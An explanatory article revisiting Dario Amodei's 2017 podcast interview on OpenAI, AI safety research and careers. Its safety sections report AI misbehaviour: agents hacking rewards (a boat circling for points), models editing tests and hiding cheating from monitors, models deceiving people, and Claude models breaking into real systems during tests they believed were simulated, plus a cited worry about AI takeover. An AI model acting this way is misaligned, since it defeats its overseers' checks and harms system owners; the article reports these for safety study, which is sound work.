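# Dario Amodei's 2017 interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast

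## What was this interview, and who was speaking?

In July 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released the third episode of its podcast, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. The host, Rob Wiblin, interviewed Dario Amodei for 98 minutes. Amodei was a physicist turned machine learning researcher who worked on safety at OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco. They discussed what OpenAI was doing, what could go wrong with advanced AI, which research might help, and how a listener could get a job in the field. Amodei later left OpenAI, co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic and became its chief executive. The interview is worth revisiting mainly because it records his views at length from before he ran a company.

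80,000 Hours gives free career advice, online and in person, to talented young people who want their work to do some good. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to help others most. Wiblin was its director of research. He still hosts the podcast, now with Luisa Rodriguez and Zershaaneh Qureshi, and 80,000 Hours now advertises it as a show about AI. The podcast was still new in 2017, and Wiblin opened the interview by apologising for the sound quality. About 36 of the interview's 98 minutes are about careers, according to the timestamps in the show notes.

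Wiblin recorded the episode at OpenAI's office some time before its release on 21 July, but he doesn't give the date. Amodei says that Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which he co-wrote, came out about three weeks before the interview. DeepMind (2017), the Google-owned laboratory that worked on the paper with OpenAI, announced it on 12 June, which suggests they recorded around 3 July. Wiblin also says that everyone is alarmed about North Korea's intercontinental missiles at the time of recording, and North Korea first flew one successfully on 4 July. A date on or just after 4 July fits both remarks, but the exact day is a guess because people were already worried about the missiles before the test.

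### Amodei's route to OpenAI

Amodei earned his doctorate in physics at Princeton. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*, he modelled circuits of nerve cells with statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a whole from its many interacting parts, and built new devices for recording from those cells. The foundation awarded him its thesis prize in 2011. The cells were in the retina. A fellow researcher told Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that the retina offered at least a chance of understanding what every cell in a complete population was doing. Amodei then took a postdoctoral job at Stanford, where he studied proteins in and around tumours.

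In November 2014 he joined the Chinese search company Baidu, where he helped lead work on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that *MIT Technology Review* named among its ten breakthrough technologies of 2016. He then spent ten months at Google Brain, a Google AI research group. He could have joined OpenAI sooner. Kantrowitz reports that Elon Musk hosted him at the dinner that led to its founding, but that he felt unsure about such a young organisation. He joined in July 2016, and told Wiblin he did so because of the researchers there and because it was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research.

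In the interview, Amodei says he moved from neuroscience to AI out of curiosity, because he wanted to understand intelligence. When he started his doctorate, studying the brain seemed the way to do that. By the end of his postdoc, AI had begun to work, and building parts of an intelligence seemed a better way to understand it than "studying the messiness of the brain".

Eight years later he gave Kantrowitz a more personal history. His father died of a rare illness in 2006, and within four years a new treatment changed it from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei switched from theoretical physics to biology because of the death. At Stanford he decided that biology was too complex for human researchers to untangle without AI. The two accounts are compatible but differ in emphasis. In 2017 he had already told Wiblin that AI got closer to the root of problems than trying to cure some disease did.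 By 2025 critics were calling Amodei a "doomer" who wanted to hold AI back, and he included the story about his father in his reply.

Wiblin introduces Amodei as a research scientist. Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a set of notes on a separate talk in the same week of July, gives him the same title. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), a podcast episode released on 29 November but recorded some months earlier, calls him team lead for safety research. He may have been promoted in between, or these may be two names for one job, but the difference hardly matters on a team as small as his.

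### The terms they use

Wiblin and Amodei talk for more than seventy minutes before Wiblin asks what reinforcement learning is, so a few definitions are useful here.

Machine learning means building systems that learn a task from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. Amodei's argument for it starts from the senses. Camera images of a face are fuzzy and vary from one picture to the next, so rules written in advance keep failing. Most of the systems in the interview are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between them.

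In supervised learning, the data come with the right answers. Amodei's example is a set of pictures labeled "dog", "cat" or "computer". After training on enough labeled pictures, the network can label one it has never seen. Its predictions don't affect what it sees next.

Reinforcement learning drops that restriction. The system, which researchers call an agent, acts in an environment, the environment responds, and the agent acts again. In the board game Go, the agent and its opponent take turns, and the agent may not find out until the end of the game whether it played well. Amodei thought this was much closer to ordinary intelligent life. Getting a doctorate or starting a family takes years of interaction with the world, and he knew of no other method that came close to capturing this.

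The reward function is the rule that scores the agent's behaviour. It is trivial to write for chess or Go because a short script can check who won, so the agent can play millions of games with nobody watching. Nobody can write such a script for holding a good conversation, and much of the safety research Amodei wanted starts from that problem.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches human ability across most tasks. Amodei preferred the term to "superintelligence". He was sure AGI would arrive eventually, but thought no one knew whether machines would then go far beyond the human level.

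### OpenAI in the middle of 2017

OpenAI was about 18 months old and had about 55 staff at Amodei's last count. It was still purely a nonprofit (it changed its form later), funded by donations, mainly from Musk, the investor Sam Altman, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through his foundation, Good Ventures. In his write-up, Wiblin says OpenAI had $1 billion at its disposal. Amodei did not confirm that, and said he was unsure whether he could give budget figures. When Wiblin asked whether OpenAI might sell services to pay for more computing power, Amodei was not sure that a nonprofit could sell things.

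OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, his co-author on the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with a third person due in a few weeks. The team made up roughly one in twenty employees. Amodei said most of the others thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. Like DeepMind, OpenAI had a safety team and concentrated on reinforcement learning across many environments, while most institutions concentrated on supervised learning. OpenAI was trying to stay smaller than DeepMind and hire more selectively.

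OpenAI's most ambitious attempt at "many environments", *Universe*, had just run into trouble. Launched in December 2016, it was a platform on which an agent used a computer the way a person does, by looking at the pixels on a screen and working a virtual keyboard and mouse. Agents connected to programs through VNC, a standard protocol for operating one computer from another, so in principle any software could be used for training. The first release offered 1,000 Flash games (small games that ran in a web browser), 100 of them with reward functions, and 80 simple browser tasks such as clicking a particular button. Amodei worked on the first agents and liked Universe as a test bed for safety, where researchers could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another, and watch how it misbehaved.

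In an ordinary training environment, the game waits while the agent computes its next move. A Universe game kept running in real time over a network with varying delays, and the many copies of the learning program ran out of step with one another. At launch, OpenAI had presented this as healthy realism and said it was surprised at how well VNC worked. Seven months after launch, Amodei told Wiblin that this kind of asynchronous communication was very hard to combine with machine learning, for reasons the team had understood only later. He called the project "a little bit ahead of its time", and OpenAI was playing it down and rebuilding the idea in a synchronous form.

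Andrej Karpathy, who led the browser-task work, has since been much harsher. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the project came "way too early" and that the whole turn to games was a misstep. His explanation also differs from Amodei's. An agent that starts with no knowledge and presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents are built on large language models, which already know much about the world before any reinforcement learning begins. Karpathy had eight more years of evidence, and his account is more convincing. It also implies that the synchronous version Amodei was looking forward to would not have fixed the main problem.

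Amodei had not been there when the founders chose the name "OpenAI", and said so more than once. He thought some people misread it as a promise of open-source software, and others, earlier on, as a plan to build AGI without precautions and give everyone a copy. As he understood it, "open" meant that the benefits of AI should reach everyone, once the problems of safety and control had been solved.

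Amodei was a little quick to call the other readings of OpenAI's name misconceptions, since people in 2015 had probably got them from OpenAI itself. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker close to Good Ventures, wrote that OpenAI had stressed the importance of distributing AI itself broadly when it launched. Open Philanthropy had disagreed, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secure, but wrote that OpenAI had moved towards that view in its more recent writing. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication.

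### How good the source is

The full transcript is online, but it contains transcription errors. "Arms race" appears once as "arms rice", "Go-playing" as "goal-playing", and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as "image now". The sentence in which Amodei explains his move from brains to AI contains the stray words "starting communication". Readers can work out most of what was meant from context, but the exact wording is too unreliable to base an argument on. According to Kaufman's notes, Amodei made several of the same points that week, including that goals are hard to specify and that feedback from experiments is needed, so the transcript seems sound on substance.

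The "Highlights" at the top of the web page need more care because they are Wiblin's third-person summary and leave out Amodei's hedges. Wiblin writes without qualification that many unsolvable problems will become much more straightforward with superhuman AI. Amodei does say that such a system could eventually end disease and war, but when asked how much AGI would speed things up, he guesses "pretty fast" and adds that he doesn't think anyone knows what they are talking about on the question.

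80,000 Hours also had a stake in the topic. Wiblin closes by telling listeners that the organization is coaching people for jobs at places like OpenAI, which it considers among the most valuable roles anyone could take. 80,000 Hours measured its success by the careers it changed. Open Philanthropy thought the work was valuable overall but complained that some of 80,000 Hours' documents on the subject were "salesy" and claimed too much credit.

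That complaint comes from a funder the two organisations shared. Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI and $1,125,000 for 80,000 Hours. Good Ventures lists the OpenAI grant among its own, and its *80,000 Hours — General Support* (2017) dates the 80,000 Hours grant to March 2017, the same month Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the OpenAI grant. The OpenAI grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on its website.

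Podcast listeners heard only that Moskovitz was a donor to OpenAI. None of this gives much reason to doubt that Amodei meant what he said, and Wiblin did press him on whether the risks were overblown. It more likely affected which questions Wiblin left out. He never asked whether taking a job at OpenAI might make matters worse, though the episode directed listeners towards jobs there.

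## What safety research did Amodei want, and how has that agenda fared?

Amodei wanted safety research that people could test on existing machine learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had set out a programme a year before the interview. It described five ways in which machine learning systems can cause accidents, meaning harm that their designers did not intend, and suggested experiments on each.

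### Why "concrete" problems?

Amodei told Wiblin he was unhappy with how two groups talked about safety. People worried about advanced AI discussed it very abstractly, in terms of incentives and utility functions (rules that rank outcomes by how good they are), and left many assumptions unstated. He couldn't see what a researcher was supposed to do about any of it. Machine learning researchers largely thought safety meant fearing that malevolent machines would attack their creators, or worried that talking about safety would feed that fear. He called this "a silly state of affairs".

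Amodei's own worry came from building speech recognition. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech transcribes Americans perfectly but does terribly on a British or Indian accent, and nothing warns the user that it is failing. Engineers can fix this one accent at a time by adding data. Amodei wanted general principles that would at least statistically guarantee how a system would behave, and very few people seemed to be looking for them.

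Nobody could experiment on AGI because nobody could build it. Amodei proposed working on a present-day problem of the same kind and updating the techniques as systems became more powerful. He admitted that such work might not carry over to AGI. But he was "pretty suspicious" of research without an empirical feedback loop, because people fool themselves so easily when they can't check a long chain of reasoning against reality.

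Kaufman recorded a more specific argument from Amodei that week. An intelligent system predicts its environment, acts on its predictions, and carries out complex goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, which made sense while the goals were as simple as winning at Go or recognising handwriting. Amodei feared that work on prediction and action would get so far ahead of work on goals that people would reach AGI with hardly any practice at specifying complicated ones. Research on goals would probably catch up by itself if AGI took a long time, but the risk was much higher if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling. Progress since 2017 has looked more like the second case.

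Kaufman also asked why altruists should work on safety when companies already want systems that do as they are told. Amodei replied that companies will tend to underinvest in safety and transparency because these are difficult subjects with short-term benefits but larger long-term ones.

### Five problems with three causes

Amodei and colleagues sort their problems by what went wrong in building the system.

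The designer may write down the wrong objective, in which case the system does harm even if it learns perfectly. One way this can happen is through negative side effects. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room might knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't list everything else the robot should leave alone. A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking, where the system scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Amodei's example for Wiblin was a boat race in Universe that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets, which also gave it bursts of speed, and circled there without finishing the race.

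The paper has several pages on possible fixes for side effects, which show what Amodei meant by work that people could actually do. If the designer penalises any difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot has a reason to resist all change, including changes that people make. It is better to compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. A third idea is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, measured in bits of information, but a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit because the robot can either press it or not. None of these ideas worked as it stood, but each was specific enough for someone to test and improve.

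The problem of scalable oversight arises when the designer has the right objective but checking it often is impractical. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, and it could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object. Amodei pointed out in *Transcript*, a conversation Conn (2016) published for the Future of Life Institute, that nobody would buy such a robot. The robot has to ask a few times and then guess, and the guesses can be subtle, since a concert ticket is valuable only until the concert is over.

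Finally, a system with the right objective can still fail because of how it learns. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try things it doesn't understand, and one of them might be putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Research on safe exploration tries to prevent such accidents. Another problem, distributional shift, occurs when a trained system encounters something unlike its training data. For example, Google's photo-labelling software tagged Black people as gorillas. Amodei attributed this to training photographs that contained mostly white people and a lot of animals. He thought the software should at least have recognised that the images were unfamiliar and been careful about labelling them.

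Amodei's list in the podcast differs slightly from the 2016 paper's. He treats scalable oversight as part of the problem of wrong objectives and never mentions safe exploration, so he describes four problems, although Wiblin speaks of five. He adds adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a system fail, perhaps to sabotage a self-driving car. He also adds transparency, now usually called interpretability, which the paper left out.

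### Learning what people want from their choices

Amodei pointed mainly to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* as evidence that concrete safety work was possible. The paper addresses reward hacking and scalable oversight. Its method is meant for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a reward function for it.

It uses two kinds of neural network, a policy that chooses the agent's actions and a reward model that predicts how much a person would like what the agent is doing. At first the policy acts at random. The program shows a person pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says they can't tell, in which case the program discards the pair. The reward model learns to fit the choices so far, the policy learns to get more of the predicted reward, and the program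 takes new clips from the resulting behaviour. To save the person's time, the researchers trained three reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, though in some tasks this made the results worse.

The reward model needs some way to connect rewards with choices. Add up its predicted rewards over each clip, and call the totals R1 and R2. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

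exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

If the totals are 2 and 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. People make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, so the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability in the example to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

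Christiano and colleagues tried this on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agent and blacked out the part of the screen where the games show the score. Human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment and took 30 minutes to 5 hours of a person's time. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots that trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal in most games and beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers ran each task only once with real people, so no single result is strong evidence.

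The backflip better shows what the method was for, since nobody knew how to write a reward function for one. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On the podcast, Amodei recalled it taking a few hundred comparisons and about 30 minutes.

One failure that matters more in hindsight occurred when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of what people wanted. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. A learned reward function could be hacked like a hand-written one, and the remedy was for people to keep providing comparisons during training.

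### Was this the right research?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagreed with Amodei about where to begin. At the time, MIRI worked on safety mainly through mathematics and logic, and it thought catastrophe was the likely default. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) contrasts the two approaches. MIRI's older agenda followed the principle "start with the least well-understood long-term AI safety problems", which MIRI thought needed the most work and were most likely to change how people saw everything else. By MIRI's account, Amodei and his co-authors started with the long-term problems most applicable to current systems, because the research community could most easily connect those to its existing work. MIRI hoped that a formal theory of reasoning and decision-making would give "very strong guarantees about the behavior of advanced AI systems". Without such a theory, it expected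 alignment to be "a much more difficult task".

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later essay, challenges the feedback loop itself. It argues that science usually has "unlimited retries", but that with a sufficiently powerful system people will have to get alignment right "on the first critical try". In Amodei's terms, the objection is that methods researchers have tested on weak systems will face a distributional shift when applied to strong ones.

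In 2017 Amodei accepted that powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own, but he doubted that anyone could identify them so far ahead and thought it sensible to start on the ones people could already see. He also expected formal methods to become more productive once researchers understood how they fit with neural networks, for instance in a system where a network suggests steps and a logical engine checks that each one is valid. This is a good defence of doing empirical work first, but it doesn't help much with the problem that safety methods may have to work on the first critical try, which his approach still doesn't fully address.

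The two sides were also closer than the interview suggests. By July 2016, MIRI planned to spend about half its time on a new machine learning agenda, and several problems on that agenda overlap with Amodei's. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports a significant shift that year towards research better suited to experiments in code, while work on the older theory continued.

Some of Amodei's own colleagues had the opposite doubt. He told Wiblin that they saw the new papers as ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to AGI. He planned to write more papers that drew the connection. If his colleagues turned out to be right, he said, he would merely have worked on a different part of machine learning and would have lost little. That is a reasonable justification for the bet, but it doesn't settle whether the work was connected to AGI. Amodei had also told Kaufman that safety work should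 let people perform new tasks and be worth doing even for someone who ignored long-term safety. Work that meets this standard will usually make AI more capable as well, so his colleagues' doubt had some basis.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examines three of the five problems through real cases. For safe exploration, it discusses the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. But the operator had been looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely reviewed operators' behavior, though they had a way to do so. American accident investigators attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture". For side effects, the paper discusses a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, for which the company released viewing records to get better recommendations and exposed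 its subscribers' private lives. Raji and Dobbe argue that such harm is often a trade-off that the people in charge make knowingly, at the expense of others with less power.

Amodei and his co-authors could answer that they had limited themselves to unintended harm and had said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and policy. That covers the Netflix example but is less convincing about the Uber crash, which was an accident by their own definition. A better pedestrian detector might have saved the woman's life, but so might a manager who did the job, and sorting accidents by technical cause makes it easy to overlook the manager's part.

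### Preference learning won, and reward hacking came with it

Learning from human preferences is now a standard part of training language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure very close to the one in the 2017 paper, except that people compare two written answers instead of two clips. Developers usually add a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from its starting version.

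Reward hacking has persisted, and Wang and colleagues think it results from the training method itself. A single score can't capture everything people care about, so good and bad answers sometimes get the same score, and intensive training pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. Language models learn to write too much and to agree with the user because raters tended to reward both. Some developers now replace human judgement with automatic checks, such as running tests on a program, which works well until a model learns to change the tests. Wang and colleagues' survey also covers evidence that models that learn harmless-looking shortcuts can later deceive people in other settings.

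Researchers can often see this happening without being able to stop it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) explain that loopholes get harder to close as training environments become more complex, and that a model may learn to hide its cheating if researchers penalise whatever a monitor catches. They ran 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when hacks came to make up at least half of a model's attempts. Models that cheated more at the start didn't always reach that point sooner. Using a few runs on a small model, their simulator could predict when a larger model would typically reach it, with an error of about 11%. They then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, and the model trained for almost twice as long before reaching that point. Amodei asked for this sort of work in 2016, on a problem he had named, though the method delays cheating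 without preventing it.

Christiano, the human-preferences paper's lead author, has become more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The boat in the lagoon showed the same problem in a far less capable agent. Other experts disagree with his forecast, but Christiano knows the method as well as anyone.

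Distributional shift also has a recent parallel. Amodei's 2017 example was an AGI that trains in a simulation and then unintentionally breaks things in the real world. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests they had been told were simulations, and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The parallel is loose because these models had that evidence and recklessly carried on.

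### Interpretability

Amodei told Wiblin that a neural network's decisions, such as moving left or bending a joint, come with little explanation. If researchers could break these decisions down, they could check that a system wasn't doing the right thing for the wrong reasons, which might lead it to do the wrong thing in another situation. His co-author Chris Olah was already working on this. Olah had contributed to Deep Dream, which is known for its strange computer-generated images but began as a way to see what most activates a given unit in a network.

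Amodei was optimistic that people would come to understand neural networks better, but much less sure that this would help. Even if researchers could understand every unit, there would be too many units for anyone to read, and someone would still have to find a way to use that knowledge to correct bad behaviour. He didn't know whether or how this could be done, but he still called the research urgent.

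*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, April 2025) proposed using interpretability like a brain scan, to check a finished model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Amodei described an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic's researchers had also found more than 30 million "features", patterns inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, though he thought that even a small model might contain a billion. His target was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

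That date is now very close. The exercise showed that the tools can help people find a flaw they know exists, which is much easier than certifying that a model has none. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that behaves well in one setting may still behave badly in another, which was the reason Amodei gave in 2017 for wanting to look inside models.

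## What career advice did Amodei give, and how much of it still holds?

Amodei's main advice was to get very good at machine learning. When Wiblin asked about the natural path to working at OpenAI or somewhere similar, Amodei said people needed a very strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety. Plenty of people already had the interest, but few had the skill, and OpenAI didn't lower its technical standard for people who wanted to work on safety. Amodei had also noticed that people who understood machine learning better tended to grasp the safety problems better, provided they thought about them.

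Amodei's advice was about the kind of safety work that excited him. MIRI's mathematical work called for a different background, but he wanted the people doing it to learn machine learning too. He thought someone who believes a learned system can't be made safe should know enough to explain why and describe the alternative.

### Degrees, laboratories and job prospects

Amodei saw no reason for a young student who wanted to work in machine learning to do a doctorate in any other field. For doctoral programmes, he listed "the usual suspects": Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal. OpenAI hired many people from doctoral programmes because its staff knew the professors, and it was keen to interview students who had published impressive papers as first author.

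He then gave so many exceptions that the doctorate sounds more like a convenient route than a requirement. Some people left their programmes after a year or two, did an internship at OpenAI or DeepMind, and got a job. Chris Olah never went to college, though he had to prove more than someone with a degree would. Amodei had done no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. He advised people who already had a doctorate in another subject not to take a second one. An internship would be enough, or Google's Brain Residency, a year of learning machine learning alongside its researchers. Google wanted a doctorate for some jobs but didn't mind the field, and OpenAI cared even less.

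After the degree, he generally recommended working in industrial labs over universities, and he counted OpenAI as one even though it was a nonprofit. Industrial labs had more computing power and were winning the competition for talent, and he thought most of the groundbreaking work of the previous couple of years had come from them. He admitted to some bias and said many people would disagree. Besides OpenAI and DeepMind, he recommended Google Brain, where Olah was thinking about safety, and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

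Wiblin asked whether safety work might hurt someone's prospects elsewhere. Amodei thought not, because it takes much the same skills as other machine learning research. A colleague had recently left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla. This was evidently Andrej Karpathy, who was already well known and wasn't a safety researcher, so his move is a poor guide to what an ordinary safety researcher could expect. Safety work can now pay well. Gray Swan has advertised a job for a *Machine Learning Engineer* to work on AI safety at $160,000 to $257,000. The drawback Amodei dwelt on was that there were few papers to build on and nobody had defined success. Safety researchers therefore had to be willing to set their own direction, which he liked doing.

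### The self-test

Amodei also suggested that people test whether they were suited to AI research by choosing a recent paper, coding its model themselves, trying to get it working quickly, and checking whether their results matched the published ones. He thought this was a good proxy for how well someone would do in graduate school and on the test OpenAI gave applicants. People who found it painful and really disliked it wouldn't like the research either, on safety or anything else. If they could do it quickly, or found it addictive, that was a sign to continue.

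Amodei would give the same advice to a 17-year-old. He suggested starting with DQN, or deep Q-learning, which DeepMind published in 2013. A DQN agent learns to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. He also suggested policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, especially A3C. In A3C, many copies of an agent play at once, and training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. The work would use the programming language Python and TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks. The main expense was a graphics card, at about $1,000, and Amodei had considered buying cards for teenagers who couldn't afford one. Anyone who got stuck could take existing DQN code and try to improve it.

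Copying a published result tests a person's coding, debugging and patience, and shows whether they like that kind of work. Amodei expected implementing models to take up more than half of the job, so it made sense to test for it. But he also told Wiblin that the most important thing was to make original discoveries, and the exercise shows very little about whether someone can do that.

### Did it work?

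The best evidence is Daniel Ziegler, who appeared with Catherine Olsson on a later episode of the same podcast, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Ziegler studied computer science at MIT and started a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford, but went on leave after two weeks. He asked Amodei how to prepare for a job on OpenAI's safety team. Amodei sent him a colleague's list of about fifty papers on reinforcement learning and told him to read them all and implement some. Ziegler spent six weeks doing this with a housemate, sometimes for 12 hours a day. OpenAI then hired him as the safety team's first research engineer.

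Olsson described Ziegler's preparation in a guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (80,000 Hours, 2018). Ziegler and his housemate got through 20 to 30 of the papers. They implemented DQN and several policy gradient methods, spending two to ten days on each, and tested them on very easy tasks before moving to harder ones such as Atari games. They kept fixing bugs in one method, PPO, until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's version.

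Ziegler did well afterwards. According to METR's page *Daniel Ziegler*, he spent three years at OpenAI working on GPT-3 and on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the successor to the method in Amodei's 2017 paper. He then worked on alignment at Redwood Research for two years. Later he led research on AI agents at METR, but he has since left. A bibliography, *Daniel M. Ziegler*, lists at least 11 papers from 2019 to 2025, including one on reward hacking.

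This shows that the route existed, but it is weak evidence of how many people could follow it. Amodei set the exercise and led the team that hired Ziegler, so the preparation was bound to suit the interview. Ziegler already had a strong computer science background and some research experience in another field. He said that he had been lucky, that his knowledge was still shaky after the six weeks, and that he had "skated by" on some of the basics in his interviews. Olsson stressed luck even more. She had decided to leave her doctorate just as OpenAI needed people with her skills.

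Olsson also doubted the exercise, saying that advice to reimplement papers "can often tangle people up" because a beginner can't see what to do first or tell whether they are making progress. Papers also leave out crucial tricks. Ziegler found that small details of how OpenAI's code prepared the Atari images mattered more than bugs in his program. He and his housemate once lost a week because a TensorFlow function was silently failing to pass on the signal that the network learns from. Olsson preferred to start with a structured online course, or to read working code line by line until she understood every choice in it.

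Her objection weakens the half of Amodei's test that concerns aptitude. A beginner who has a miserable time may lack aptitude for the work, or may have picked a paper that leaves out an important step, and Olsson told listeners that mysterious bugs weren't a sign that they were bad at machine learning. The other half, about enjoyment, has some support. Ziegler said that a couple of good software engineers decided not to continue after trials on OpenAI's safety team because they found machine learning too much of a pain. They could have learned this sooner by trying it at home.

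Matthew Rahtz tried the exercise on the human-preferences paper itself, and his report, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), shows that it can take much longer than Ziegler's six weeks. Rahtz had expected to take three months as a side project and thought that was pessimistic. It took eight months and cost about $850 in rented computing. He was stuck for a couple of months on an error in how his program scaled rewards and images. Near the end, he reran a setup that he thought was working and found that it succeeded only one time in three. He felt that his engineering had improved a lot but that his research ability, which he had wanted to improve, hadn't. He decided that the harder part of research was having ideas that were both interesting and practical, which took a wide knowledge of concepts and good "taste".

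### What 80,000 Hours says now

The 2018 guide is more lenient than Amodei was. It includes a version of his exercise, which it says should take at least 200 hours of focused work, but it says that some safety teams will hire good software engineers with no machine learning experience. It suggests that readers email their study plan to the team they want to join before they start studying. A February 2022 update says that the need for software engineers seems even greater and that newcomers need less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implies. It suggests one-year fellowships at companies for those who want training without a full doctorate. 80,000 Hours still features the guide on its page about technical safety research, along with the Ziegler and Olsson episode and a 2017 review of machine learning doctorates.

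Olsson's advice on doctorates has probably aged better than Amodei's. She compared a doctorate to a hackerspace, a shared workshop that is very useful to people who bring a project but not much use to those who just turn up and start plugging things together. She recommended a doctorate for people who had their own research question or a particular mentor in mind. Her own three years of doctoral study had gone badly, partly because she lacked a clear goal and had little company.

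Amodei's view of what was scarce seems to hold up less well. The undated guide *How to be an AI safety research engineer* warns that hiring managers won't care how good an engineer is if the applicant doesn't care about any of the issues. That fits Amodei's second requirement but suggests that employers can't assume applicants meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in July 2025 that the field needed people in law, policy, security and operations as well as machine learning researchers. He listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on, many with clear goals. Amodei had good reason to set such demanding requirements in 2017, when newcomers had to help invent the field.

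### The self-test when AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the skill that the self-test measures is no longer scarce. People may still be needed to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this by separating those decisions from the coding. In each of eight AI research tasks, a "researcher" described experiments in words, and an AI model, Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The researcher was either another AI model or one of 24 human experts, whose recent employers included OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same AI coder as the AI researchers and the same 40 hours on a single powerful chip, but they weren't allowed to use AI to plan experiments or interpret results.

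Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models by how much computing time they saved. If the best expert attempt at a task needs 20 hours to reach a certain result and a model needs 10, the model scores 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, against $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

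So the models have already passed good researchers at part of what Rahtz called taste. But the tasks gave quick, clear scores, which most research doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also supplied the problems, so they didn't test whether a model can pick one worth solving. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new idea, but neither did any of the human submissions, so this isn't evidence of a human advantage.

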